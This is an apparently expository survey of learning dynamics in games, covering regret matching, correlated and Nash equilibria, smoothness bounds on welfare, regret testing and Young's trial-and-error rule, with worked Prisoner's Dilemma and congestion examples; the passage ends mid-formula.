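Hart and Mas-Colell built a learning rule on internal regret in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). After playing action $j$, the agent computes its regret $R(j,k)$ for every alternative $k$. In the next round it switches to $k$ with probability $R(j,k)/c$, and otherwise repeats $j$. The constant $c$ must be large enough to leave some chance of repeating $j$. According to Talebi, any value above $2M(m-1)$ suffices for an agent with $m$ actions and payoffs between $-M$ and $M$.

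In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $c = 2$ is large enough. Suppose both players start with A and repeat it for four rounds. Each would have earned 0.3 more per round from B, so each switches to B with probability 0.15. If player 2 switches and player 1 stays with A for another four rounds, player 1's average regret falls to 0.25 and its chance of switching to 0.125. The chance never drops below 0.1 per round, so a player switches to B within ten rounds on average. It never switches back, because A would have earned less than B in every round and the regret for not playing A is therefore zero. Both players end up at (B,B) permanently.

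The result depends on agents having some chance of repeating their last action. Suppose two agents earn 1 for choosing the same action and nothing otherwise, and always switch when they regret their last action. If they start out mismatched, both switch at once every time, so they stay mismatched forever. Under regret matching, one eventually switches while the other repeats its action, and they match.

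Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every agent uses regret matching, the frequencies of play converge with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria. The link between regret and equilibrium is an identity. Grouping the rounds by the profile played, and writing $\Phi_T[a]$ for the frequency of profile $a$, gives

$$D_i^T(j,k) = \sum_{a:\; a_i = j} \Phi_T[a]\,\big[U_i(k, a_{-i}) - U_i(a)\big].$$

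The right-hand side is what agent $i$ would gain by playing $k$ whenever a mediator who draws profiles from $\Phi_T$ recommends $j$. In a correlated equilibrium no such gain is positive, so all internal regrets go to zero exactly when the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

It remains to show that agents can make their regrets vanish. The argument is easiest for a close relative of regret matching, in which the agent chooses its probabilities $q$ so that the flows between actions balance:

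$$\sum_k q(k)\,R(k,j) = q(j) \sum_k R(j,k) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Let $u(j)$ be the payoff that action $j$ will turn out to have in the next round, which the agent does not know yet. The round adds $u(k) - u(j)$ to the total behind $D(j,k)$ if the agent plays $j$. Weighting these expected additions by the current regrets gives

$$\sum_{j,k} R(j,k)\,q(j)\,\big[u(k) - u(j)\big] = 0,$$

because the balance condition makes the coefficient of every $u(j)$ zero. On average, then, the new addition is at right angles to the regret the agent already has, whatever the others do. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the total regret vector grows by at most a fixed amount per round. After $T$ rounds its length is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and regret per round is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

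Regret matching does not require the agent to solve for $q$. After many rounds, average regrets change slowly, so the switching probabilities stay nearly constant over a long block. Play therefore settles close to $q$ within the block. But with this simpler rule, the guarantee no longer holds against every opponent, because one who knows the rule can keep the agent's regrets positive.

The frequencies can converge to the set without converging to any one equilibrium. If they ever stayed inside the set, all regrets would be zero and every agent would repeat its last action forever. The frequencies therefore either converge to a pure Nash equilibrium or leave the set again and again, by ever smaller distances.

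Regret matching is uncoupled because an agent can compute its regrets from its own payoff function and the others' past actions. Seeing its payoff vector after each round would also be enough. The agent has to remember only the round number and $m(m-1)$ running averages.

### Estimating the payoffs an agent did not see

A completely uncoupled agent can't compute its regret, because it never learns what the other actions would have earned. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2001), replace the missing payoffs with estimates from rounds in which the agent did play those actions. Writing $p_t(j)$ for the probability with which the agent played $j$ in round $t$, they substitute

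$$C_i^T(j,k) = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\sum_{t:\; a_i(t)=k} \frac{p_t(j)}{p_t(k)}\,U_i(a(t)) \;-\; \sum_{t:\; a_i(t)=j} U_i(a(t))\Big]$$

for $D_i^T(j,k)$. The weights make the estimate right on average. The agent plays $k$ with probability $p_t(k)$ and then counts the payoff $p_t(j)/p_t(k)$ times, so the expected contribution is $p_t(j)$ times the payoff of $k$. That is what $k$ would have contributed, on average, in the rounds when the agent played $j$.

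Suppose player 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma plays A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, against an opponent who always cooperates. Each payoff from B is then multiplied by nine when estimating regret. If player 1 plays B in 10 of 100 rounds, the estimated regret is $(9 \times 8 - 45)/100 = 0.27$, which equals the true regret. If it plays B only 7 times, which would not be unusual, the estimate drops to 0.04, although the true regret is 0.28.

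Such errors average out, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that any limit point of the frequencies of play is a correlated equilibrium. But the agent has to keep trying every action, since one it has stopped playing yields no data. Experimenting at a fixed rate has a cost, at least in the original rule, where it brings the frequencies only close to the set of correlated equilibria. (Regret testing, Foster and Young's rule for completely uncoupled agents, uses estimated regret to look for Nash equilibrium instead.)

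### How fast regret can fall

No rule can guarantee total external regret below the order of $\sqrt{T}$ against an arbitrary sequence of payoffs. But when all agents use the same smooth rule, their strategies change gradually, so their payoffs do too, and each agent can predict its next payoff vector. Optimistic rules respond to past payoffs plus a predicted payoff vector, which is usually a copy of the last one. Their regret then depends on how wrong the predictions are.

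Liu and colleagues list the bounds derived from this idea for agents who see their expected payoff vectors. The table shows how each agent's total external regret grows when payoffs are between 0 and 1.

| Year | Growth with the number of rounds $T$ | Scope and other factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $T^{1/4}$ | Any number of agents |
| 2020 | $T^{1/6}$ | Two agents only |
| 2021 | $\log^4 T$ | Any number of agents |
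| 2022 | $\log T$ | Also proportional to the number of actions |
| 2025 | $\log T$ | Grows with only the squared logarithm of the number of actions |
| 2026 | None | Polynomial in the number of agents |

The last row gives Liu and colleagues' own result that if every agent uses their rule, no agent's total regret ever exceeds a constant, however long the game lasts. Earlier work had bounded the *sum* of the agents' regrets by a constant, but one agent's large negative regret could offset another's large positive one. Their rule predicts payoffs from the pattern of past changes as well as the last value. With $N$ agents, it in effect takes differences of the payoff sequence $N$ times. Doing this directly could magnify oscillations by a factor of $2^N$, so the rule first smooths the sequence with moving averages, which keeps the factor below $e$, about 2.7.

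A constant bound on total regret means that regret per round falls like $1/T$. The result settles a question of principle, but for two agents with two actions each, the stated bound is about $2 \times 10^{41}$. No agent can regret more than 1 per round, so the bound is trivial until the game has lasted about that many rounds. The theorem also prescribes a learning rate of about $10^{-39}$ in this case. Two players who followed it in the Prisoner's Dilemma would start by cooperating with probability 1/2 and would still cooperate almost half the time after $10^{38}$ rounds. Liu and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise the exponents in the bound, and larger learning rates may well work in practice. The 2021 bound calls for similar caution because, ignoring constants, $\log^4 T$ is smaller than $\sqrt{T}$ only after about 200 billion rounds.

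These fast rates concern external regret and hence coarse correlated equilibrium. For the stricter set of correlated equilibria, *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* provides a logarithmic bound. (Swap regret lets the agent replace every action at once, each with a different one, so it is at least as large as internal regret.)

The fast rates also depend on agents seeing *expected* payoffs. Suppose two players toss fair coins in Matching Pennies, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They are at the equilibrium, and their regret in expected payoffs is zero. But in the payoffs they actually receive, one side of the coin will have done better by luck, and after 10,000 rounds a player's total regret for not having always played that side is about 80 on average. Hart and Mas-Colell use the same point to show that their $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate is the best possible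 when agents see actions. The constant bound of 2026 doesn't contradict that limit, because it applies to regret in expected payoffs.

Agents who see only their own payoffs can still achieve vanishing external regret. The textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* explains a general way to convert a rule for full feedback into one for this case. However, learning takes longer with less information. In two-player zero-sum games where players see full vectors of expected payoffs, a constant sum of regrets brings their averaged strategies within about $1/t$ of equilibrium after $t$ rounds. Ignoring constants, they reach a gap of 0.01 in 100 rounds, while completely uncoupled players would take 10,000 at Fiegel and colleagues' rate.

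### Low regret and low welfare

Low regret is compatible with low welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each round in which an agent cooperates (plays A) adds at least 0.2 to its regret for not playing B. An agent whose total regret is at most $R$ has therefore cooperated in at most $5R$ rounds. If its regret is 1,000 after a million rounds, it has cooperated in at most 5,000 of them. Under every rule with low external regret, not just regret matching, average welfare tends to 0.4, compared with an optimum of 1.0. The tighter a rule's regret bound, the fewer rounds agents can spend at the optimum.

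Regret leaves out most of the benefit of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent's regret ignores any effect of others' actions on its payoff that is the same whatever the agent does. When player 1 cooperates instead of defecting, it loses 0.2 or 0.3 and player 2 gains 0.5 or 0.6. Player 1's regret includes its own loss but not player 2's gain. Player 2's regret doesn't include the gain either, because it compares player 2's actions while holding player 1's fixed.

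### Games in which low regret guarantees welfare

In some games, low regret is enough to keep welfare within a fixed factor of the optimum. Computer scientists had long measured the damage from selfish behaviour by the price of anarchy, which compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the social optimum. Because agents may never reach a Nash equilibrium, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, assumed only that agents have low external regret. They called the resulting ratio the price of total anarchy and found that it is no worse than the price of anarchy in several classes of games.

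Roughgarden later explained why, by isolating the inequality that many of the older proofs relied on. Let $a^*$ be a social optimum. A game is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if every profile $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_i U_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \lambda\,W(a^*) - \mu\,W(a).$$

The left side is the sum of the payoffs each agent would get by switching alone to its part of the optimum while the others stay at $a$. (The original definition requires the inequality at every pair of profiles, but requiring it at one optimum is enough for the welfare bound.) Smoothness means that an agent can secure a reasonable payoff by doing its part of the optimum, even if nobody else does theirs.

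The welfare bound follows in two steps. Let $\overline{W}$ be average welfare over $T$ rounds and suppose each of the $n$ agents has average external regret of at most $r$. Each agent then earned at least what it would have earned from $a_i^*$, minus $r$. Adding over agents and applying the inequality in every round gives

$$\overline{W} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_i U_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}(t)) - nr \;\ge\; \lambda\,W(a^*) - \mu\,\overline{W} - nr,$$

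and therefore

$$\overline{W} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,W(a^*) - \frac{nr}{1+\mu}.$$

As regret vanishes in a $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth game, agents secure at least a share $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the optimal welfare. For example, Roughgarden shows that a class of games that includes competition between firms over where to build facilities is $(1,1)$-smooth, which guarantees at least half the optimum. The proof doesn't require convergence, so the guarantee holds even if play cycles forever.

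When agents minimize costs, the inequality becomes $\sum_i C_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \le \lambda\,C(a^*) + \mu\,C(a)$, where $C$ is total cost, and average cost ends up at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ times the minimum. The best-known case is congestion games with linear costs. Agents choose sets of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and a road with $x$ users costs each of them $\alpha x + \beta$, where the constants $\alpha, \beta \ge 0$ may differ between roads.

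Suppose that a road has $x$ users now and would have $x^*$ at the optimum. An agent who switches to its optimal route finds at most $x + 1$ users on the road, including itself, and $x^*$ agents make such a switch. The road therefore adds at most $(\alpha(x+1) + \beta)\,x^*$ to the left-hand side. For non-negative integers,

$$x^*(x+1) \;\le\; \tfrac{5}{3}(x^*)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x^2.$$

Summing this over all roads shows that the game is $(\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$-smooth. If agents have vanishing regret, their total cost in the long run is therefore at most $\tfrac53 / \tfrac23 = 2.5$ times the minimum.

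A small example shows that the factor can't be improved. Three drivers stand in a circle, each with two roads of their own, $g$ and $h$, and the delay on a road is the number of drivers on it. A driver's short route uses their own two roads. The long route uses both roads of the next driver and the $h$ road of the previous one. If everyone takes the short route, each driver's delay is 2 and the total is 6. If everyone takes the long route, every $h$ road carries two drivers and every $g$ road carries one, so each driver's delay is 5 and the total is 15. A driver who alone switches to the short route finds three drivers on their $h$ road and two on their $g$ road, counting themselves, so their delay is still 5. The drivers can therefore stay on the long routes forever with no regret.

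The drivers would also have no regret on the short routes. Low regret rules out totals above 15 but doesn't determine where the total falls between 6 and 15. Selecting the best coarse correlated equilibrium takes a different kind of rule.

In this example the bad outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden proves more generally that, for congestion games with any given set of allowed cost functions, the worst ratio is the same for agents with vanishing regret as for pure Nash equilibria. In other games, regret learners can do worse. Blum and colleagues show that when each agent puts a job on one of $n$ parallel machines and the social cost is the load on the most heavily loaded machine, the price of total anarchy grows at least like $\sqrt{n}$, exponentially faster than the price of anarchy. In games where agents form a network by building links, smoothness can fail altogether, because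 an agent that replaces its current links with its links at the optimum may disconnect the network, which makes the cost infinite.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is also smooth. At (B,B), an agent who switches alone to A earns 0, so the inequality requires $0 \ge \lambda - 0.4\mu$, or $\mu \ge 2.5\lambda$. The theorem therefore guarantees at most a share $\lambda/(1 + 2.5\lambda)$ of the optimal welfare, which is always below the 40% that (B,B) achieves.

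### Stable mixed equilibria and strategic Pareto optimality

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) makes a more optimistic claim about selfish learning. It studies which mixed equilibria agents can reliably learn. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed that the eigenvalues of an uncoupled rule sum to zero near a mixed equilibrium in Jordan's game. The same is true of simple payoff-seeking rules near any fully mixed equilibrium, so either some deviations grow, or all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary and, to a first approximation, the agents circle the equilibrium. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues are imaginary whichever payoff-raising directions the agents move in, as they are at the equilibrium of Matching Pennies.

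A little randomness in agents' responses can damp the circling that keeps them from converging. In So and Ma's rule, each agent moves a small fraction of the way towards a slightly randomised best reply. Less randomness brings the resting point closer to the equilibrium but requires smaller steps. If the equilibrium and every point near it are uniformly stable, agents who start close enough can approach the equilibrium at a rate of about $T^{-1/2}$.

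Their main theorem says that such an equilibrium $x^*$ is also strategically Pareto optimal, at least compared with nearby strategies. To define this, they subtract from each agent's payoff what it would have earned from its equilibrium strategy against the same opponents:

$$\tilde{U}_i(x) = U_i(x) - U_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}).$$

The equilibrium is strategically Pareto optimal if no $x$ makes $\tilde{U}_i(x)$ positive for every agent. In Matching Pennies, one player's $\tilde{U}_i$ is always the negative of the other's, so they can't both be positive.

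So and Ma also state a converse in their introduction, that an equilibrium that is not uniformly stable cannot be strategically Pareto optimal. Jordan's game is a counterexample. In this game, $\tilde{U}_i$ is positive only if player $i$ and the next player deviate from 1/2 in opposite directions, and three players in a circle can't all do that. The equilibrium is therefore strategically Pareto optimal, even though gradient play spirals away from it.

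The paper says its result rules out the kind of behaviour seen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which seems to overstate the result. The theorem does not cover (B,B), which is not a mixed equilibrium, but (B,B) would pass the same test. Player 1's $\tilde{U}_1$ is its payoff minus what B would have earned, which is never positive, whatever player 2 does. Like regret, this definition removes the benefit that each player gets from the other's cooperation.

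The same subtraction can hide large gains at mixed equilibria. Suppose each player in Matching Pennies also receives a gift of 10 whenever the *other* plays H. Players can't influence their own gifts, so the equilibrium is still to toss a fair coin, and it is still uniformly stable and strategically Pareto optimal. Each player earns 5 on average there, for a welfare of 10. At (H,H), player 1 would earn 11 and player 2 would earn 9, for a welfare of 20. Both would be better off, so the equilibrium isn't Pareto efficient in the ordinary sense. The gift doesn't change players' regrets, so regret matching still takes them to the coin-tossing frequencies.

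## Reaching Nash equilibrium from one's own payoffs

A completely uncoupled agent can't check whether its own strategy is a best reply. Foster and Young nevertheless found a rule, regret testing, under which two such agents play close to a Nash equilibrium in nearly every round of any finite game. With the same information, the regret-based rules of the previous section bring only the long-run frequencies of play close to correlated equilibrium, which need not be Nash.

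### Regret testing

Foster and Young describe the rule as the routine of a person with a shelf of hats. Each hat contains $h$ tickets labeled with actions, so it represents a mixed strategy whose probabilities are multiples of $1/h$. A day lasts $s$ rounds. In each round the person draws a ticket from the current hat, plays the action on it and puts the ticket back. With a small probability $\lambda$ per round, a phone call distracts the person, who then picks an action uniformly at random instead.

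At the end of the day, the person works out the average payoff $\hat\alpha$ from the rounds off the phone. For each action $j$, they also work out the average payoff $\hat\alpha_j$ from the rounds in which they were on the phone and played $j$. The difference

$$\hat r_j = \hat\alpha_j - \hat\alpha$$

estimates their regret for not having played $j$ all day. If any of these differences exceeds a tolerance $\tau$, the person takes a new hat at random. Otherwise they keep the old one for another day.

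The estimate makes sense because the opponent also keeps the same hat all day. Suppose player 2 always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If player 1 cooperates with probability $p$ under its current hat, it earns $0.2(1-p)$ on average, and it learns from the phone calls that defecting earns 0.2. Its regret is the difference, $0.2p$. With a tolerance of 0.01, player 1 therefore keeps the hat only if $p$ is at most 0.05, apart from sampling error.

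Foster and Young require only that a player choosing a new hat pick each one with probability at least $\gamma > 0$, whatever happened that day, so the new hat doesn't have to be better than the old one. Players find an equilibrium by chance and stay there because they tend to keep the hats they have.

### Why two players find an equilibrium and stay there

Neither player can tell when they have reached an equilibrium, and a day of unlucky draws can make them leave it. The proof therefore has to show that they take much less time to reach an equilibrium than they spend there before leaving.

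Leaving is easy to bound. Let $m$ be the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. If neither player could gain more than $\tau/2$ by switching, Foster and Young show that the probability of anyone changing hats at the end of the day is at most

$$\theta = 12m\,e^{-\lambda\tau^2 s/256m},$$

which shrinks exponentially as days get longer.

Reaching an equilibrium is harder, because both players may have to change strategies at the same time. In Matching Pennies, where player 1 wins if the coins match, suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin and player 2 always plays T. Player 2 wins half the time whatever it does, so it has no regret and keeps its strategy. Player 1 could win every round by playing T, so it draws a new strategy at random. In the only equilibrium, both players toss fair coins, and player 1 can't reach it alone. But player 1 may draw a strategy that plays T three-quarters of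 the time. It could then raise its win rate from 75% to 100% by always playing T, and player 2 could raise its own from 25% to 75% by always playing H. Both now have regret, so both redraw, and they may pick fair coins together.

A dissatisfied player can unsettle a satisfied one in this way unless the satisfied player has a strategy that is a best reply to everything the other might do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, nothing player 2 does will make player 1 regret always defecting. This case is harmless because player 1 will keep defecting long enough for player 2 to find its own best reply. When neither player has such a strategy, the probability that they move within two days from any state that is not close to equilibrium to one that is close is at least $\rho = \gamma^3/8$. A general bound on Markov chains then limits the share of days they spend in any one bad state to $2\theta/\rho$.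 Since the number of hats determines $\gamma$, one can first choose enough hats for the desired accuracy and then make days long enough for $\theta$ to be negligible.

The bounds in the proof require very long days. With two actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a target accuracy of 0.1, they require hats of more than 54,000 tickets and days of more than $6 \times 10^{17}$ rounds. These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary.

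Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result for finite recall does not apply to regret testing, because a player's current hat (its mixed strategy) depends on a random draw that may have happened arbitrarily long ago.

Their proof for fixed settings excludes games in which some strategy is almost, but not quite, always a best reply, because a player with such a strategy may take too long to move. Foster and Young get around this by gradually tightening the tolerance and the other settings. Behaviour then converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-person game, and each player has to store only $2m + 3$ numbers. The players must switch to the stricter settings at the same time, which requires some coordination even though they are assumed not to know about each other.

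### More players and firmer convergence

With three or more players, those who are dissatisfied may be unable to make the others dissatisfied, and Foster and Young left open whether regret testing works in all such games. Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, show that a modified version works in almost all of them. They prove that in a generic game, one without special coincidences in the payoffs, if the satisfied players' strategies are not part of an approximate equilibrium, the dissatisfied players have a chance, bounded away from zero, of drawing strategies that give at least one satisfied player regret. More players can therefore become dissatisfied, one at a time if necessary, until they can move to an equilibrium together.

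Germano and Lugosi also let each player redraw its strategy with a small probability even when it has no regret. The search can then reach any part of the strategy space, so its long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it started.

To make the strategies converge with probability one, the players divide time into regimes with increasingly strict settings, fixed in advance by a sequence $\varepsilon_1 > \varepsilon_2 > \dots$ whose sum is finite. In each regime, a player searches only near the strategy it had at the end of the previous one, and goes back to searching everywhere only if its regret is large. Restarting the full search in each regime would send players far from equilibrium infinitely often. Regime $\ell$ ends away from equilibrium with probability of order $\varepsilon_\ell$. Because these probabilities have a finite sum, only finitely many regimes end away from equilibrium,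 and from then on the players' strategies converge to a single Nash equilibrium.

For games with ties, Germano and Lugosi have each player add a small random number to its payoff at every action profile before play begins. The perturbed game is generic with probability one, and its equilibria are approximate equilibria of the original. They state that the method also works for players who see only their own payoffs. This seems doubtful as described, because such a player can't distinguish two profiles that give it the same payoff, and so wouldn't know which number to add.

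The procedure is still close to exhaustive search. The number of rounds it needs grows exponentially with the total number of actions. It also requires all players to use blocks of the same length that start at the same time.

### Trial and error with four moods

Young later removed the need for statistics by looking only for pure equilibria. In Young's rule, interactive trial and error learning, each agent has a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods. A content agent plays its benchmark action, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it tries another. Watchful and hopeful agents always play their benchmark action. The table shows what happens next, depending on how the payoff compares with the benchmark payoff. Benchmarks stay the same unless the table shows a change.

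| Current mood | Payoff lower | Payoff equal | Payoff higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, experimented | Content | Content | Content; the new action and payoff become the benchmarks |
| Content, did not experiment | Watchful | Content | Hopeful |
| Watchful | Discontent | Content | Hopeful |
| Hopeful | Watchful | Content | Content; the new payoff becomes the benchmark |

A discontent agent picks an action uniformly at random in every round, regardless of its benchmarks. After each round it becomes content with some probability. If it does, the action it just played and the payoff it just received become its new benchmarks. The probability may rise with the payoff, but it must never be 0 or 1.

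The rule treats a change in payoff differently depending on who caused it. An agent that repeats its benchmark action and gets a different payoff knows that another agent has changed its action. Young calls it an active error when an agent tries an action that turns out no better, and a passive error when it keeps playing an action that has become worse.

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are content at (A,A), with benchmark payoffs of 0.5. Player 1 experiments with B, earns 0.8 and adopts it. Player 2 keeps playing A and now earns 0. If player 2 only compared experiments with its benchmark, it would try B, earn 0.2, which is less than 0.5, and return to A. It would repeat this forever, because its benchmark dates from when player 1 played A. Under Young's rule, player 2 becomes watchful after the first bad round and discontent after the second. It then tries actions at random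 until it settles on one with an up-to-date benchmark.

The extra round of waiting keeps a player from raising its benchmark after a one-round gain. Suppose both players are content at (B,B), with benchmarks of 0.2, and player 1 tries A once. Player 1 earns 0 and goes back to B. Player 2, still playing B, earns 0.8 for that round. If player 2 immediately raised its benchmark to 0.8, the next payoff of 0.2 would be below its benchmark and set off a search, so a single failed experiment could move play away from the equilibrium. Instead, player 2 becomes hopeful, earns 0.2 in the next round and is content again.

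The players therefore leave (B,B) only after two experiments, together or in close succession, while one is enough to start them moving away from (A,A). As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, they spend nearly all their time at (B,B), even though both would be better off at (A,A).

### Young's theorem and its proof

Young's theorem applies to any interdependent game with at least one pure Nash equilibrium. A game is interdependent if, at every action profile, any group that leaves out at least one agent can change the payoff of someone outside it by changing its own actions. If all agents follow the rule and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, they can play a pure equilibrium in any desired share of rounds below 100%. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they play when there are several.

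The proof has to show that agents can always reach an equilibrium without two experiments at once. If everyone is content but the profile is not an equilibrium, some agent can raise its payoff with a single experiment. As long as nobody else loses, benchmark payoffs only go up, which can't continue indefinitely in a finite game. So either the agents reach an equilibrium, or one agent's gain makes another discontent.

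Discontent can then spread without further experiments. By interdependence, the discontent agents can change the payoff of some agent outside their group. If they happen to lower it for two rounds, the outsider becomes discontent too. If they can only raise it, they may do so for two rounds, until the outsider expects the higher payoff, and then return to their old actions for two more rounds. The outsider becomes discontent because its original payoff is now below what it expects. Once all agents are discontent, there is a positive chance that they all play their parts of an equilibrium in the same round and become content with it.

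Young uses a theorem about trees to get from single transitions to long-run shares of time. A tree for a state $z$ has one arrow out of every other state, and following the arrows always leads to $z$. The stochastic potential of $z$ is the lowest total resistance of any such tree. Only states with the lowest stochastic potential can be stochastically stable. If $z$ is not an equilibrium state, one can redirect its lowest-resistance tree to an equilibrium state $e$. Adding a path from $z$ to $e$ raises the total resistance by at most 1, and removing the path that led out of $e$ lowers it by at least 2. So $e$ has a lower stochastic potential than $z$, and $z$ is not stochastically stable.

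Trial and error doesn't need the interdependence condition in two-player games. For example, it can reach (γ,γ) in the three-by-three game where agents with 1-recall never can. Suppose both players are content at (α,α), with payoffs of 1 and 0. Player 2 experiments with β and gains, which leaves player 1 with 0 and makes it discontent after two rounds. Searching at random, player 1 may play β twice and stay discontent, which reduces player 2's payoff to 0 and makes it discontent too. In the next round they have a one-in-nine chance of playing (γ,γ), and both may then become content.

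With three players, the condition matters. Young gives an example in which player 3's payoff is constant. Once content, player 3 never changes its action, because no experiment improves its payoff and nothing the others do affects its mood. If that action is not part of any pure equilibrium, the other two players cycle forever, even though the game has a pure equilibrium.

Young also sketches a version in which agents ignore payoff changes below a given size. This leads them to approximate equilibria if groups can change outsiders' payoffs by more than that amount. Mixed equilibria are harder to reach because agents would have to average payoffs over long samples, and because interdependence can fail once they randomise. In Matching Pennies, for example, a player who tosses a fair coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does, so the opponent cannot change that player's mood.

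### Forms of convergence that are out of reach

Agents who follow Young's rule never stop experimenting, so they keep leaving the equilibrium. Some defect of this kind is unavoidable, because Babichenko proved that no completely uncoupled rule makes play converge almost surely to a pure Nash equilibrium in almost all games that have one. Uncoupled agents can achieve this convergence by remembering only the last two rounds.

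In a 2010 version of the paper, Babichenko shows that completely uncoupled agents with finite memory also can't meet an apparently weaker standard, which is to make the share of rounds at a pure equilibrium tend to exactly 1 in almost all games that have one. Young's rule needs only finite memory, but the share it achieves stays slightly below 1. If ten agents each experiment with probability 0.001, experimentation alone will keep them away from their equilibrium about 1% of the time.

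Agents can still reach approximate equilibria. Babichenko constructs a completely uncoupled rule with finite memory under which agents almost surely play an ε-equilibrium in every round from some point on. One relevant difference is that an agent can keep experimenting at an approximate equilibrium if its experiments are rare enough to lower its average payoff only slightly, whereas a single experiment moves play away from a pure equilibrium.

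Germano and Lugosi's theorem is consistent with these limits because it concerns the agents' strategies rather than the actions they draw. The agents may also converge to a mixed equilibrium in a game that has a pure one, and they must remember longer and longer stretches of play.

### Prices, quantities and other continuous actions

The rules so far rely on trying every action, or every hat, which is impossible when the action is a price or a quantity. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2020), in *Learning with minimal information in continuous games*, propose a rule for such cases, the dampened gradient approximation process. In step $n$, an agent whose current action is $x$ tosses a coin to get $\sigma = +1$ or $-1$, plays $x + \sigma/(n+1)$ and observes the change $\Delta u$ in its payoff. It then moves to

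$$x' = x + \sigma\,x\,\Delta u.$$

For example, an agent whose action is 10 at step 99 might try 10.01. If its payoff rises by 0.002, it moves to 10.02. It would also move to 10.02 if it tried 9.99 and its payoff fell by 0.002. The factor $x$ makes movements smaller near zero and keeps actions positive.

Every agent explores at the same time, so each payoff change mixes the agent's own effect with everyone else's. Unlike Young's agents, these don't try to tell the two apart in any given round. To a first approximation,

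$$\sigma_i\,\Delta u_i \approx \frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma_i\sigma_j \frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_j}\Big).$$

Because the coin tosses are independent, $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ averages to zero and only the agent's own effect remains. In the long run the process follows gradient play with an extra factor,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial x_i}.$$

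Gradient play doesn't converge in every game, so the guarantees depend on the class of game. Bervoets and colleagues assume that each agent's payoff rises up to a unique best reply and falls beyond it. They also assume that if one agent's action helps another, the other's action helps the first. As long as actions stay bounded, the process then converges almost surely to a stable Nash equilibrium in games with strategic complements, where each agent wants to do more when the others do more. It also converges to the unique equilibrium of concave games. In games with a kind of potential, a common function that rises when any agent improves its own payoff, it converges if the equilibria are isolated points.

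Whether agents toss their coins independently affects which outcome they reach. Bervoets and colleagues mention a 2004 study by Huck and colleagues in which firms keep changing output in the same direction as long as their profits rise. Those firms converge to the outputs that maximize their joint profit instead of the Nash equilibrium. If all firms cut output together, each observes the effect of the joint cut, which can raise every firm's profit even when a firm cutting alone would earn less.

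### Firms that overlook their rivals

Payoffs in real markets also depend on the past, for instance when prices adjust slowly. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies agents with quadratic costs whose actions linearly affect a shared state that changes over time. Each agent observes the state and its own actions and knows its own costs. This is more than a completely uncoupled agent knows, but each agent behaves as if it were alone.

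In their main example, two firms choose outputs $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the price follows

$$p_{t+1} = k\,p_t + (1-k)\big(a - b(q_1 + q_2)\big) + \text{noise},$$

where $k$ measures how sticky the price is. Suppose firm 2 produces $c + d\,p_t$. From firm 1's point of view, the price then follows

$$p_{t+1} = (1-k)(a - bc) + \big(k - (1-k)bd\big)\,p_t - (1-k)b\,q_1 + \text{noise}.$$

This is the form firm 1 would expect if it had no rival. When it fits such an equation to its data, it gets the stickiness and the level of demand wrong, but it correctly predicts how the price will respond to its own output as long as firm 2's behaviour stays the same. The policy it computes from this model is therefore close to a best reply to firm 2, which it doesn't know about.

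Each firm re-estimates its model after increasingly long periods and randomly varies its output by shrinking amounts to keep the estimates informative. Chu and colleagues prove that the firms' policies converge almost surely to the Nash equilibrium, at a rate of up to about $t^{-1/4}$. The main condition is that exact best replies would reduce the policies' distance from equilibrium by at least a fixed proportion each time. In simulations where the equilibrium is unstable, the policies keep oscillating.

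In simulated markets with two firms, even firms that converge earn lower profits while learning than at equilibrium, whether price stickiness is low or high. Publishing the market's total output speeds up convergence substantially.

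## Selecting the equilibrium with the highest total payoff

Young's trial and error rule keeps agents at a pure Nash equilibrium most of the time, but it doesn't determine which one if the game has several. The three drivers in the earlier congestion example are in equilibrium when they all take their short routes, with a total delay of 6, and also when they all take their long routes, with a total delay of 15. Pradelski and Young (2012), in *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems*, modify the rule so that agents spend nearly all their time at the pure equilibrium with the highest welfare, which for the drivers means taking the short routes. The agents still see only their own payoffs.

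### Two acceptance probabilities

The agents keep the benchmarks and four moods of Young's rule, but become choosier about what they accept. Under the old rule, a content agent always adopts an experiment that pays more than its benchmark. Under the new one, it does so with probability $\varepsilon^{G(\Delta)}$, where $\Delta$ is the gain in payoff. A discontent agent, which tries actions at random, settles on the action it has just played with probability $\varepsilon^{F(u)}$, where $u$ is the payoff it has just received. Both exponents are decreasing linear functions,

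$$F(u) = f_0 - f u, \qquad G(\Delta) = g_0 - g\Delta,$$

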